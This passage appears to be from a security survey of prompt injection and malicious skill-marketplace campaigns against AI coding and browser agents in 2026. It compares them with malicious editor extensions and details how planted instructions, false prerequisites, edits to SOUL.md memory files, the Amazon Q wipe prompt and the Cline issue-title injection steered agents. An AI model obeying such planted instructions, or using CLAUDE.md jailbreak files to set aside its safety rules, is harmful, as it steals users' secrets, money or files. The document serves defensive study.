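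The attacker in this case forged the user's request and did not need to write any instructions for the model. The tasks were part of Anthropic's own product, and Claude was right to treat them as legitimate. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have been just as vulnerable, because the failure occurred in ordinary software before the model read anything. Developers can fix the flaw in that software by checking whether a click is genuine, so it is easier to close than the one in the GitHub case.

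The attack requires the victim to install a malicious extension. Manifold Security rated it high severity by default and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", a setting that lets Claude read the data silently. Permission settings therefore affect how much harm an attack can do, even when they did not contribute to the original flaw.

Browser agents are an attractive target because they work in accounts the user is already logged in to. Check Point Research describes a controlled test in which one malicious calendar invitation caused Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to leak the user's saved passwords. In another test, researchers led an AI browser through an entire phishing scam in less than four minutes, with no human involved.

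### Planted instructions on the public web

Several teams have searched the web for instructions aimed at AI systems. Google's researchers scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and simple experiments, according to a summary on daily.dev. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one page with an instruction for visiting agents to "Tweet like a bird", and other pages designed to obtain access keys or make the agent delete every file on the user's machine.

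A study cited by Check Point Research scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 planted instructions, or roughly 13 per million addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that human visitors do not see. Marketers, publishers and site owners wrote some of them, for example to get a more favourable description of a product. Other researchers confirmed ten cases aimed at committing fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys. These numbers are small, but an average over the whole web may understate the risk to an agent whose searches lead it to pages an attacker has promoted.

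The company Zscaler documented two active campaigns in which hidden instructions on malicious websites caused agents to make unauthorised payments and trust fake sites. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) reports that they caused financial losses, although an AI system wrote that summary. If the summary is right, the campaigns did the kind of harm that the researchers' demonstrations only simulated.

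In December 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported an instruction that closely resembles the "backup" example from research on skills. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* reports that 531 web domains served the same file at an address where agents often look for a plain-text version of a page. The file described itself as a skill for continuous backups and told coding agents to copy a project's entire saved history to a service called GitCopies at the start and end of each work session and after important changes.

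The instructions in the file were not hidden, and some of its advice was sensible, such as never saving passwords in the project. The destination, GitCopies, was more suspicious, because its domain had been registered only a month earlier and, according to the file, the server's login did not protect the stored projects. Of the 523 hosts with a recorded address, 521 were in two neighbouring address ranges belonging to one hosting company, which suggests a single operator or shared software. Most of the sites were obscure, though 20 were among the million most popular domains. Unit 42 does not know whether any agent obeyed the file or how long the sites had been serving it.

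### Detections and criminal tools

Check Point Research also counts the malicious prompts that its security products detect. Detections of short ones stayed broadly stable in early 2026, while detections of long ones rose about fivefold between March and May, when they reached nearly 1% of all prompts observed. Long malicious prompts are more typical of documents and web pages than of messages that people type, so Check Point Research concludes that indirect prompt injection is becoming a practical threat.

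The conclusion is reasonable, but the figures are only indirect evidence for it. Check Point Research notes that prompts include more large blocks of outside text as companies adopt agents, so detections of long malicious prompts could rise even if the proportion of poisoned documents stayed the same. A detection also does not show that an agent would have obeyed the prompt. In the attacks the company reviewed in late 2025, the most common goal was to extract an application's system prompt, which is usually less damaging than stealing a user's files.

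Criminals have also begun selling tools for indirect prompt injection. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint has seen sellers offer them by subscription on underground forums. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, covered their development in August. The advertisements are good evidence that sellers expect demand but weaker evidence that the tools work, since criminals exaggerate what they sell. Check Point Research found that buyers of chatbots built for crime often complained about their quality.

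Some criminals use agent instruction files to jailbreak their own agents. During a breach of Mexican government agencies, the attacker put hacking instructions in a CLAUDE.md file so that their own agent would set aside its safety rules in every session. Criminal forums now sell ready-made files for this purpose. This jailbreaking should not count as evidence that criminals are hijacking other people's agents.

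### From single cases to success rates

A working demonstration proves that an attack is possible and can identify the missing check, but it does not show how reliable the attack is. An attack that works once in a hundred tries needs a different response from one that works every time. Invariant Labs published a successful run against GitHub's server without saying how many attempts it had taken. Forever Security gave success rates, but they apply only to planted instruction files and to the versions of Codex and Claude Code that it tested.

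The number of known victims is also a poor measure of how common attacks are. An agent can leak data while completing the task its user asked for, so the user has little reason to investigate. Scans of the web can count planted instructions but not the agents that read them, and a security company sees only its own customers' traffic. An attack's reliability is easier to measure, because researchers can run it many times against the same agent and count both failures and successes.

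## Attacks through skill marketplaces

An attacker who publishes a skill first has to persuade people to install it. On a marketplace, users can judge an unfamiliar skill by its name, author, downloads or stars, and the result of any review. In 2026, attackers got around all of these checks. Most wanted to install an infostealer, a program that steals passwords, access keys and other secrets.

Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Their reports are good evidence that a malicious skill existed, because other people can inspect the files. Their counts of installs and affected agents are harder to check.

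### ClawHavoc and the false prerequisite

In early February 2026, Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, with help from his own OpenClaw agent. Koi reported 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

A typical ClawHavoc skill was advertised as a way to summarise YouTube videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet, and its documentation looked professional. The attacker claimed under "Prerequisites" that the skill needed another program to work. Windows users got a download link, and Mac users got a script to copy from a text-sharing site and run. The Mac script installed Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals sell on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, login keys for other machines and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows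 program could also record what the user typed.

The attackers disguised their skills to attract particular groups of users. Koi counted 111 skills aimed at cryptocurrency users, 57 at YouTube users and 34 at people who bet on the prediction market Polymarket. Another 17 were presented as tools for connecting an agent to Gmail, Google Drive and similar services. Twenty-nine had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch anyone who mistyped it.

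Other researchers found the same campaign. VirusTotal, a file-checking service, published two reports that week, the second of which was *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026). In the first, it traced 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub account, and the Windows and Mac programs it analysed were identical to files that Koi had found. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and 386 more by 2 February, all connected to a server that also appears in Koi's report. These counts overlap, so their sum would overstate the number of malicious skills.

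By 16 February, Koi had raised its count of malicious skills to 824, in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The new finds included fake security scanners. Koi is the only source for that count, and it offers a tool that checks skills against its list. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a later count by Acronis, another security company. Neither Koi nor VirusTotal reported how many machines the malware infected.

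The false prerequisite could deceive a person, an agent or both. VirusTotal describes users who follow the setup steps by hand. Unit 42 describes similar text as an instruction to the agent, which can run the script itself if it has shell access. Many genuine skills also require extra software, so an agent that refused every setup step could not use them.

Users could not rely on a skill's name or author to judge whether it was safe. Many malicious skills had plausible names, and a single account could publish hundreds of skills before anyone stopped it. An ordinary antivirus check would not have solved this problem. When VirusTotal examined one of the account's skills, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool, no antivirus program flagged it, because the package contained almost no code. The harmful program was on another site, and VirusTotal described the skill's workflow itself as the malware.

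A few skills in Koi's audit hid malicious code in their own scripts. One tool for searching Polymarket had more than 460 lines of code, most of it genuine, and a hidden command that gave the attacker live control of the machine. Koi thought the command ran when the agent searched for a market, but VirusTotal found that it ran even if the agent only loaded the script to read its help text. Because the tool also worked as promised, its written instructions did not have to deceive the agent. The model may never have read the script, in which case it could not have flagged the hidden command.

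### Changes to an agent's memory

Removing a malicious skill does not always remove its effects. Some skills in the early campaigns, disguised as automatic updaters, set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attackers' server after the user had deleted the skill. VirusTotal's second report describes a method that changes the text an agent reads at the start of every session, so it needs no program running in the background.

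OpenClaw keeps its agent's personality and standing rules in a file called SOUL.md, and further instructions in AGENTS.md. A skill called devinism, which its author presented as "the first AI religion", came with an installer that added reminders to both files. Even if the user deleted the skill's folder, the reminders could remain and keep influencing the agent.

The author called devinism a "benign memetic virus" and was fairly open about its purpose, so it is weak evidence of crime, but it does show that a boundary was missing. A user who installs a skill gives it authority over one kind of task, but a line that the skill adds to SOUL.md applies to everything the agent does. VirusTotal warns that an attacker could use the same method to make an agent run commands without asking. The user would have approved one installation, and the agent would then treat the added line as one of its own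 rules. This could happen even if the skill's name and author were genuine.

Another skill, wake-up, invited agents to join a "collective consciousness". It instructed them to recruit other agents and to contact the author's server every four hours for updates and new instructions. The server recorded which agents had referred which others. VirusTotal calls this a "semantic worm", after the programs that copy themselves between machines, because the skill would spread through persuasion in ordinary language. If there was any deception, it was aimed at the agent, which would start promoting the skill alongside its owner's work. VirusTotal thinks the skill may be an art project or a social experiment, and does not report whether any agents recruited others.

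A weather skill named evilweather suggested a command that displayed a forecast for London and also added the skill author's key to the list of keys the computer accepts for login. The forecast would reassure a person or an agent that the command had worked as described. The key would have let the author log in later without the agent, but only if the machine accepted remote logins. VirusTotal regards the skill as a proof of concept.

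### Harmful skills that passed screening

ClawHub responded to the February reports by screening skills with VirusTotal and another scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five harmful skills that users could still download. It does not say how many skills it examined, and its five cases do not show what proportion of harmful skills the screening missed. Unit 42 and Koi are not entirely independent sources, because Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells Koi's product.

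Three of the five delivered malware. Two of them, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for analysing financial markets. They used ClawHavoc's false prerequisite with a new server and a different infostealer. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other, although more than 300 skills had used the same trick in February. The third delivered Atomic Stealer from a server that ClawHavoc had used, and its author had packaged the skill so that many scanners would fail to inspect it properly. The security company JFrog had exposed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May. The false prerequisite could again fool either the user or the agent, and now a favourable review could add to the user's confidence.

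The other two skills made money without malware. One, called money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from an outside website. Each product came with a referral link, which credits the referrer when someone signs up, and the skill's instructions required the agent to use these links. The publisher could edit the list at any time, changing what every installed copy recommended.

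Affiliate fraud usually involves intercepting a link that someone was already going to click. With money-radar, the agent also made the recommendation, so its user could mistake an advertisement for expert advice. This is a real case of prompt injection without malware, in which the agent followed its instructions correctly and the user was deceived.

The skill's file mentioned that the links tracked referrals, but a person who asks an agent for advice normally sees the answer, not the file. Many comparison websites earn referral fees, so the links could have an innocent explanation. That is less likely because, according to Unit 42, the website had appeared in earlier campaigns that tampered with text people copied and pasted.

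The second skill, letssendit, organised agents to launch a cryptocurrency token. Its instructions had each agent send some Solana, an established cryptocurrency, to a wallet that the skill's operator controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy the new token before giving any to the agents. The price rose as people bought the token, so the operator, buying first, would pay the least. The token would then go on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. The operator could sell at the higher price and leave later buyers with the losses, a fraud known as a pump and dump.

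Unit 42 calls letssendit a documented case of such a scheme, but it does not report how much money the operator collected or how many agents took part, so the evidence is stronger for the scheme's design than for its success. The agents again followed the skill's instructions. Their owners had at least installed a skill about a token launch, but the scheme was designed to exploit outside buyers, who had installed nothing.

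Review was the main signal that failed in both cases. A malware scanner finds little to flag in a skill that fetches a product list or makes a payment, because agents also do these things for legitimate reasons. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with screening.

### A linked page that changed after review

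The publisher of money-radar could change an agent's advice without editing the skill. In June 2026, the security company AIR used the same weakness to make agents run a script.

AIR's researchers built a skill called brand-landingpage, which they presented as a way to design a web page for a brand using Stitch, a Google tool. They submitted it to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, and it was accepted within days. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

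The skill's files contained no malicious code. They directed the agent to a website that AIR owned for help installing Stitch's software. The link at first led to Google's genuine documentation, and the skill passed every scanner AIR tried. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems.

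*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) checks AIR's account against the traces left on GitHub, including the submission and its review. The skill's file was still available there in September. Hoppe points out that its instructions would be sensible in a legitimate skill. The agent had to treat the online documentation as authoritative because the software was new, and complete the installation without bothering the user with technical details. Only the web address was wrong, and a reader would have had to know where Google hosts Stitch to notice.

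AIR deceived both the person and the agent, and popularity and review both failed as signals of safety. The 36,000 stars were for the whole collection, so they didn't show that anyone had tried AIR's skill. The scanners had checked the skill's own files but not what the linked page might later contain. Keeping the skill at a fixed version would not have helped, because the skill itself never changed.

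AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of every one. Nobody has confirmed the figure or the claim of full control, and The Hacker News notes that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. There is better evidence for the method, because attackers in the early ClawHub campaigns had already put their scripts on text-sharing sites, which let them change the malware without editing the published skill.

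A link in a skill can also turn bad when the skill's author has done nothing dishonest, so even a careful review of the author would not reveal the problem. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports Manifold Security's discovery that some placeholder domains, the stand-in web addresses that programmers put in examples, had begun sending visitors to scams. These domains appeared in 349 skills and in 359,000 files on GitHub, so the problem extended well beyond skills.

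### Clones that turned malicious

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs described a campaign in which attackers copied real skills and published them on skills.sh under very similar names. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* explains that the copies stayed harmless while they gained installs. The attackers then added instructions that made agents steal credentials.

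Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the changed skills made agents run an infostealer that could search more than 100 locations for secrets, including cloud account keys, database passwords and the tokens developers use to publish software. It sent whatever it found to the attackers, along with details of the machine and the project the agent was working on.

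The similar names and high install counts deceived people into choosing a copied skill over the original. The attackers added the malicious instructions only after publication, so a review at that time would have found nothing wrong. The agent then treated the new instructions as trusted, like the old ones, and followed them.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One person can account for several installs, and an install did not necessarily lead to a theft. Anyone who installed a copy before the change received a harmless version, which would have become dangerous only if an update replaced it. Zenity Labs could not say how many people had fallen victim.

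The same research found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. These figures, like the 1.7 million, come from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Microsoft and Vercel, the company behind skills.sh, removed the skills Zenity had identified, but users had to delete any copies already on their machines.

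### TrojanPony

On 26 November 2026, AIR reported a campaign by real attackers, which it named TrojanPony. Since July, the attackers had been publishing "improved" copies of popular add-ons for coding agents, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. Zahn notes in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the copies worked like the originals, so users had little reason to suspect them.

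Each copy came with a Windows program that installed malware called MopsStealer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), one copy ran the program during installation and another ran it every time someone used the skill. The program loaded malicious code that set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore certain folders and then installed MopsStealer, which survived restarts and downloaded further components, including one that stole passwords and access keys.

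The attack mainly deceived the user, who believed that a stranger's copy was a better version of a familiar tool. It took little to get the agent to run the program, because doing so looked like a normal part of installing or using the skill. The copies had familiar names, and their download pages could also look popular. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) reports that five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars in total, and that AIR's researchers suspect the count was inflated.

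Review also failed, and public warnings did not immediately correct the failure. On 29 November, three days after AIR's report, skills.sh still listed the fake ponytail with passes from three security scanners, including one made by Socket. In *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads*, Socket researcher Baskin (2026) later mapped a much larger operation that spread the same malware. Socket's work supports AIR's account of the malware, but its count covers fake software in general, so it is not a count of malicious skills.

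AIR itself counted 487 public repositories on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks of the malicious skills, meaning copies made under other GitHub accounts, which stayed online after the account that first published the skills was deleted. Another 51 were connected to a fake PC version of the game *GTA VI*, three offered fraudulent AI desktop applications, and 20 were legitimate projects that the attacker had taken over. The number of repositories is a poor guide to the number of victims, since a fork may have no users and bots had made at least 50 forks of the fake game.

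The 20 legitimate projects belonged to one developer, and the best known had 3,300 stars. The attacker used a stolen access token to add the malware and an automated task that sent the projects' secrets to a Telegram chat. Zahn and ThreatRoundup both advise people to install skills only from the original author's repository. This would have protected them from the fake ponytail, but not from the hijacked projects, because the attacker had added the malware to the author's own repositories. MopsStealer can steal the same kind of token, so attackers who infect a developer may gain another trusted account to publish from.

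## Malicious editor extensions as a comparison

Programmers were installing add-ons written by strangers years before skills existed. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free code editor, has a marketplace of tens of thousands of extensions, which add features such as colour themes, support for a programming language or an AI assistant. Anyone can publish an extension, and researchers have reported malicious ones since 2018. These reports are a useful guide to skills that carry malicious code, but a poor guide to skills that do harm through written instructions.

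### How an extension reaches the user

Most extensions are JavaScript programs. Each has a package.json file that lists the outside code it depends on and the events that start it, such as opening a certain kind of file. The developer uploads the extension with an access token, a secret string that works like a password. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, Microsoft scans every new extension and every update with several antivirus engines before releasing it, and runs it on an isolated machine to observe its behaviour. Microsoft then signs the package so VS Code can detect any later alteration. Many users let the editor install updates automatically.

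The first time someone installs an extension from a publisher, VS Code asks whether they trust that publisher. It does not ask them to approve specific permissions, because every extension has the same permissions as the editor. An extension can read and write files, connect to the internet, run other programs and change the editor's settings. *Developers Are Victims Too* (Edirimannage, Elvitigala et al., 2024) contrasts this with Android and Chrome, where an add-on has to ask for access to certain functions or data. The paper also reports 4,317 extensions that installed other extensions without the user's consent. VS Code has since added the question about trust, but a user who trusts an extension's publisher also trusts the publishers of any extensions it depends on.

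### What the editor's protections leave open

A blue check mark beside a publisher's name means that the publisher owns a web domain and has been in good standing on the marketplace for at least six months. It doesn't mean that the extension's code is safe. Of the extensions that Edirimannage and colleagues tagged as harmful, 7% came from publishers with a verified domain, though Microsoft has since made the check mark harder to get. In 2025, OX Security's *Can you trust that verified symbol* reported that an altered extension could still appear verified in several editors.

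Workspace Trust protects users from a different danger, project folders written by strangers. When a user opens a folder, VS Code asks whether they trust its authors. If they say no, it enters restricted mode and turns off any extension whose developer has not declared that it can run there. This does little against a malicious extension, because the extension's own developer makes the declaration. Edirimannage and colleagues found 542 extensions whose developers had declared full support for restricted mode.

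Users also have a reason to trust a project, since restricted mode disables features they installed extensions to get. After trusting it, they depend on each extension to handle the project's files safely. The Amazon Web Services bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q, the company's coding assistant. If a user trusted a malicious project, commands in its configuration files could run automatically.

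When Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, it removes the extension from the marketplace and VS Code uninstalls it from users' machines. Skill marketplaces have nothing as thorough. After Zenity Labs exposed the cloned skills on skills.sh, for example, users had to delete their own copies. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (June 2025) reports that the company had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code since January and removed 110. But uninstalling an extension can't recover a password it has already stolen. Microsoft's checks also cover only its own marketplace. Cursor and other editors built from VS Code's code use Open VSX, a separate registry run by the Eclipse Foundation.

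### Studies of careless and malicious extensions

In *UntrustIDE*, Lin, Koishybayev and colleagues (2024) assumed that extension developers were honest and looked for mistakes that an outsider could exploit. They considered four kinds of input an attacker might control: a project's settings, its other files, responses from the internet, and requests to a web server that the extension runs on the user's machine. They used a program-analysis tool to find extensions in which such input could reach a shell command, be run as code, or determine what the extension wrote to a file. They then examined the most widely installed of these extensions by hand and tried to build working attacks.

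The researchers collected 43,436 extensions in January 2023. Of these, 25,402 contained code, and the rest, such as many colour themes, only customised the editor. They built working attacks on 21 extensions with a total of more than 6 million installs, 5.1 million of which were of git-graph, an extension that draws a project's history. Git-graph was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's article, because it used the project's own settings to find the Git program, so a stranger's project could make it run a script instead.

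The figure of 21 is a minimum. For example, the tool found 389 extensions in which project settings could reach a shell command, but the researchers examined only the 27 with more than 40,000 installs and confirmed seven attacks. The study assumed that the user had turned off restricted mode.

Extensions can also endanger one another. *Protect Your Secrets* (2024) analysed over 27,000 extensions and found more than 2,300 that exposed passwords, access keys or similar data to other extensions. A malicious extension could therefore steal secrets that the user had given to a legitimate one. This resembles the WhatsApp attack by Invariant Labs, in which one tool's description changed how the agent used another tool.

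Edirimannage and colleagues also looked for deliberately malicious extensions. They downloaded 52,880 extensions between July and October 2023 and reported suspicious behaviour in 2,969 (5.6%). The paper at one point calls these extensions "likely malicious", which is misleading because 2,620 of them were counted only because they used outside code with known vulnerabilities. Only 26, about one in 2,000 of those downloaded, met the researchers' test for malware, which required at least four antivirus engines to flag the extension. That count may be too low, since antivirus engines miss new malware and the researchers separately found 14 extensions that directly read login keys or cloud access tokens.

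### GlassWorm

The best-known campaign against editor extensions began after these studies, on 17 October 2025, when attackers compromised seven extensions on Open VSX with malware that Koi named GlassWorm. Truesec's *GlassWorm* explains that the malware stole credentials for GitHub and npm, targeted 49 cryptocurrency wallet extensions, and let criminals send their internet traffic through the victims' machines. The attackers controlled it through the Solana blockchain, which nobody could take offline. On 19 October, ten extensions were still distributing the malware.

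Koi described GlassWorm as a self-propagating worm and reported 35,800 downloads. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) disputes both points. The malware stole credentials that attackers could use to compromise more extensions, but the Foundation says it did not spread by itself. The Foundation also says bots had inflated the download count. It has an interest in playing down an attack on its own registry, and it did not offer a better estimate of the downloads.

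Developers had accidentally left their Open VSX publishing tokens in public code repositories, and the attackers used some of these tokens to publish malware without having to break into Open VSX itself. The Foundation revoked the tokens it knew had leaked and announced that new ones would expire sooner. It also gave tokens a recognisable prefix so that automated searches could find leaked ones more easily, and said it would begin scanning extensions at publication.

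By 21 October 2025, the Foundation considered the incident "fully contained and closed". Almost a year later, Boychenko (2026) reported in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* that two malicious colour themes linked to GlassWorm had thousands of installs across Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace. Neither marketplace's checks had kept them out. A theme doesn't need code, so reviewers can treat code in one as a warning sign. That check works less well for skills, which often have a good reason to include a script.

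### Instructions to an agent in the Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its Amazon Q extension that contained an attacker's instructions to an AI agent. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the extension's build system had overly broad permissions. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and an automated process included that code in version 1.84.0. According to Red Hot Cyber, the attacker added the code on 13 July and Amazon released it on 17 July. The extension had more than 950,000 installs, though not all of them would have received that version.

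The added code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with a prompt. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* quotes the opening, which told the agent that it had access to the user's files and a shell, and that its goal was to return the computer to "a near-factory state". The order also covered the user's cloud resources. The extension did not need its own program for deleting files because the agent already had the tools to do it.

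The code deleted nothing. It ran when the extension started, but a syntax error stopped it from calling the agent, according to INCIBE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-8217* (2025). SC Media reports that the attacker claimed to have made the program defective on purpose, to expose Amazon's AI "security theater". The incident shows that someone could get destructive instructions through Amazon's release process and onto customers' machines, but not whether the agent would have obeyed them, because it never received the prompt. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

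### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to read and sort issues posted on Cline's GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the agent analysed issues from any GitHub user and could run shell commands while doing so. Each issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt.

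In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes testing the agent on a copy of the repository, where it always followed the instructions he had put in an issue title. The agent had limited permissions on GitHub and could not publish a release. However, it shared temporary storage with the automated job that published Cline's nightly test versions, and that job held publishing tokens. An attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with the shared files and steal the tokens when the job next ran.

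Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX both tie these tokens to a publisher, not to a single extension, so the token for test versions could also publish the main Cline extension. Cline had recently reached 5 million installs.

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline did not act until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. It replaced the two for the extension marketplaces, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The editor extensions were unaffected.

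The new version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added step that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. It was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines may differ. Cline emphasises that OpenClaw is legitimate software, but its claim that installing it posed no security risk is too reassuring, because OpenClaw can act with its user's permissions and the ClawHavoc campaign was targeting its users that month.

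There is good circumstantial evidence, but no proof, that the thief got the token through the issue-reading agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) records that an outsider opened and closed a series of test issues on 31 January. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly release job between that day and 3 February. On 10 February, someone emailed him claiming to have working publishing credentials for Cline. He calls the issue-reading agent the most obvious route, but only presumes that whoever published version 2.3.0 had used it.

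Cline now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens, attaches a record to each version that identifies its source code, and no longer uses shared storage in jobs that handle publishing credentials. These measures would limit the damage even if another agent followed an injected prompt. The Amazon Q attacker used a stolen credential to send instructions to an agent, whereas in the Cline case instructions to an agent probably led to the credential's theft.

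### What carries over to skills

Editor extensions have long given strangers much the same access to a user's machine as skills do, although Liu and colleagues list full user rights as one of two features that distinguish skills from earlier kinds of add-on. Skills may be easier to contain, because some agents can run a skill's scripts in a sandbox, whereas VS Code does not sandbox extensions.

Copied names are common among both malicious extensions and malicious skills. In August 2026, Mascellino reported 77 counterfeit extensions that all contacted the same web domain (*Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data*). Nineteen of them collected information about the user's code repositories and automated build systems. Later that month, Open VSX unblocked three names that a malware campaign had used, so that the real publishers could claim them (Gooding, 2026, *Open VSX Unblocks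 Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign*). Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of the malicious skills they confirmed to a single attacker who impersonated well-known brands. Microsoft automatically rejects names that are easy to mistake for a popular publisher's. ClawHub could do the same, but a site that only indexes public GitHub repositories cannot control what their owners call them.

Attackers can fake popularity on either kind of marketplace. In *Unverified extensions security issue*, a Cursor forum user complained that a malicious copy of an extension on Open VSX showed 2 million downloads, while the original had 64,000. The claim is unconfirmed, but it fits the Eclipse Foundation's account of bots and AIR's suspicion that the TrojanPony attackers had bought or faked their stars.

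A hostile update can compromise a user who has checked an extension's name, publisher and popularity. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace served an altered copy of Anthropic's official Claude Code extension for about eleven hours. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the altered copy tried to give the attacker remote access to the user's machine. Cursor said that no more than 5,000 users were affected, and that the remote login would have failed on most Mac and Windows computers because the extension lacked administrator rights. The altered extension still sent the attacker details of each machine.

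Anthropic had done nothing wrong, and its users could not have spotted the problem by reading the extension's page. Rojas (2026) explains in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the attacker used a series of stolen credentials to put the altered copies directly on the servers that deliver extensions to Cursor users. Skills are open to the same kind of attack, and to a simpler one in which someone changes a web page that the skill links to. AIR's experiment showed that such a change can make a skill malicious without any update to the skill itself.

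### Where the comparison breaks down

The text in an extension does nothing until a program uses it. The Amazon Q attacker had to write code to pass the prompt to an agent, and the attack failed because of a mistake in that code. A skill's instructions need no such code, because the agent loads them as part of its normal work. This makes a malicious skill easier to write and harder for antivirus software to detect. It also makes the attack less certain to work, because a model may refuse a suspicious instruction, while an editor runs whatever code an extension contains.

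People usually choose their own extensions, though software can influence the choice. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* describes how Cursor, Windsurf and other AI editors recommended extensions that did not exist on Open VSX, because they had inherited the list from Microsoft's marketplace. An attacker could have published malware under one of the unused names, and the editor would have recommended it. An agent that searches for skills can make the choice itself, so an attacker may only need to write a description that leads the model to select a malicious skill.

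Skills can also do harm without any malicious code. The money-radar skill needed only written advice to the agent, which Microsoft's checks for malicious programs are not designed to catch. The unauthorised Cline release installed a legitimate program that users had not asked for, but it still needed an installation command.

### What to expect from skills

The history of editor extensions suggests that attackers will increasingly steal the accounts of trusted skill authors instead of creating new ones. Leaked or stolen credentials played a part in GlassWorm, the Amazon Q incident, the Cline release and the attack on Cursor's marketplace. TrojanPony's attacker has already used the same method. Short-lived tokens should therefore help skill marketplaces too. Judging by GlassWorm's return, removing one batch of malicious skills will probably not end a campaign.

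Carelessly written skills may also be far more common than malicious ones. Edirimannage and colleagues found about 100 extensions with known vulnerabilities for every one that met their test for malware. A well-meaning developer could make a mistake similar to git-graph's, for example by writing a skill that tells an agent to follow whatever setup steps it finds in a stranger's project.

The rate of malicious extensions, roughly one in 2,000, is not a reliable estimate of the rate for skills. It dates from 2023, before GlassWorm, and comes from a marketplace that scanned every submission. It also depends on antivirus engines, which can't judge written instructions. Extensions were multiplying more slowly, too. Lin and colleagues report that Microsoft's marketplace grew from 39,000 to 47,000 extensions in nine months. ClawHub almost doubled in three months of 2026, which left much less time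 to review each new skill.

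## How many published skills are malicious

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to about 17%. Most date from the first half of 2026, and several describe the same marketplace within days of each other. The researchers examined different collections and disagreed about what to count. A few attackers also uploaded so many near-identical skills that they changed the figure for a whole marketplace.

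### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues give the lowest estimate. They collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026, then narrowed the set in three steps.

The researchers first searched every SKILL.md file and script for 14 patterns common in known attacks, such as collecting access keys or downloading a program and running it. Fixed patterns work poorly on ordinary prose, so they also used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to look for instructions that overrode the user's wishes, were hidden from readers or pushed the agent towards unsafe actions. This search flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4% of the total. Many harmless skills match the same patterns, since a skill that works with an online service usually needs an access key.

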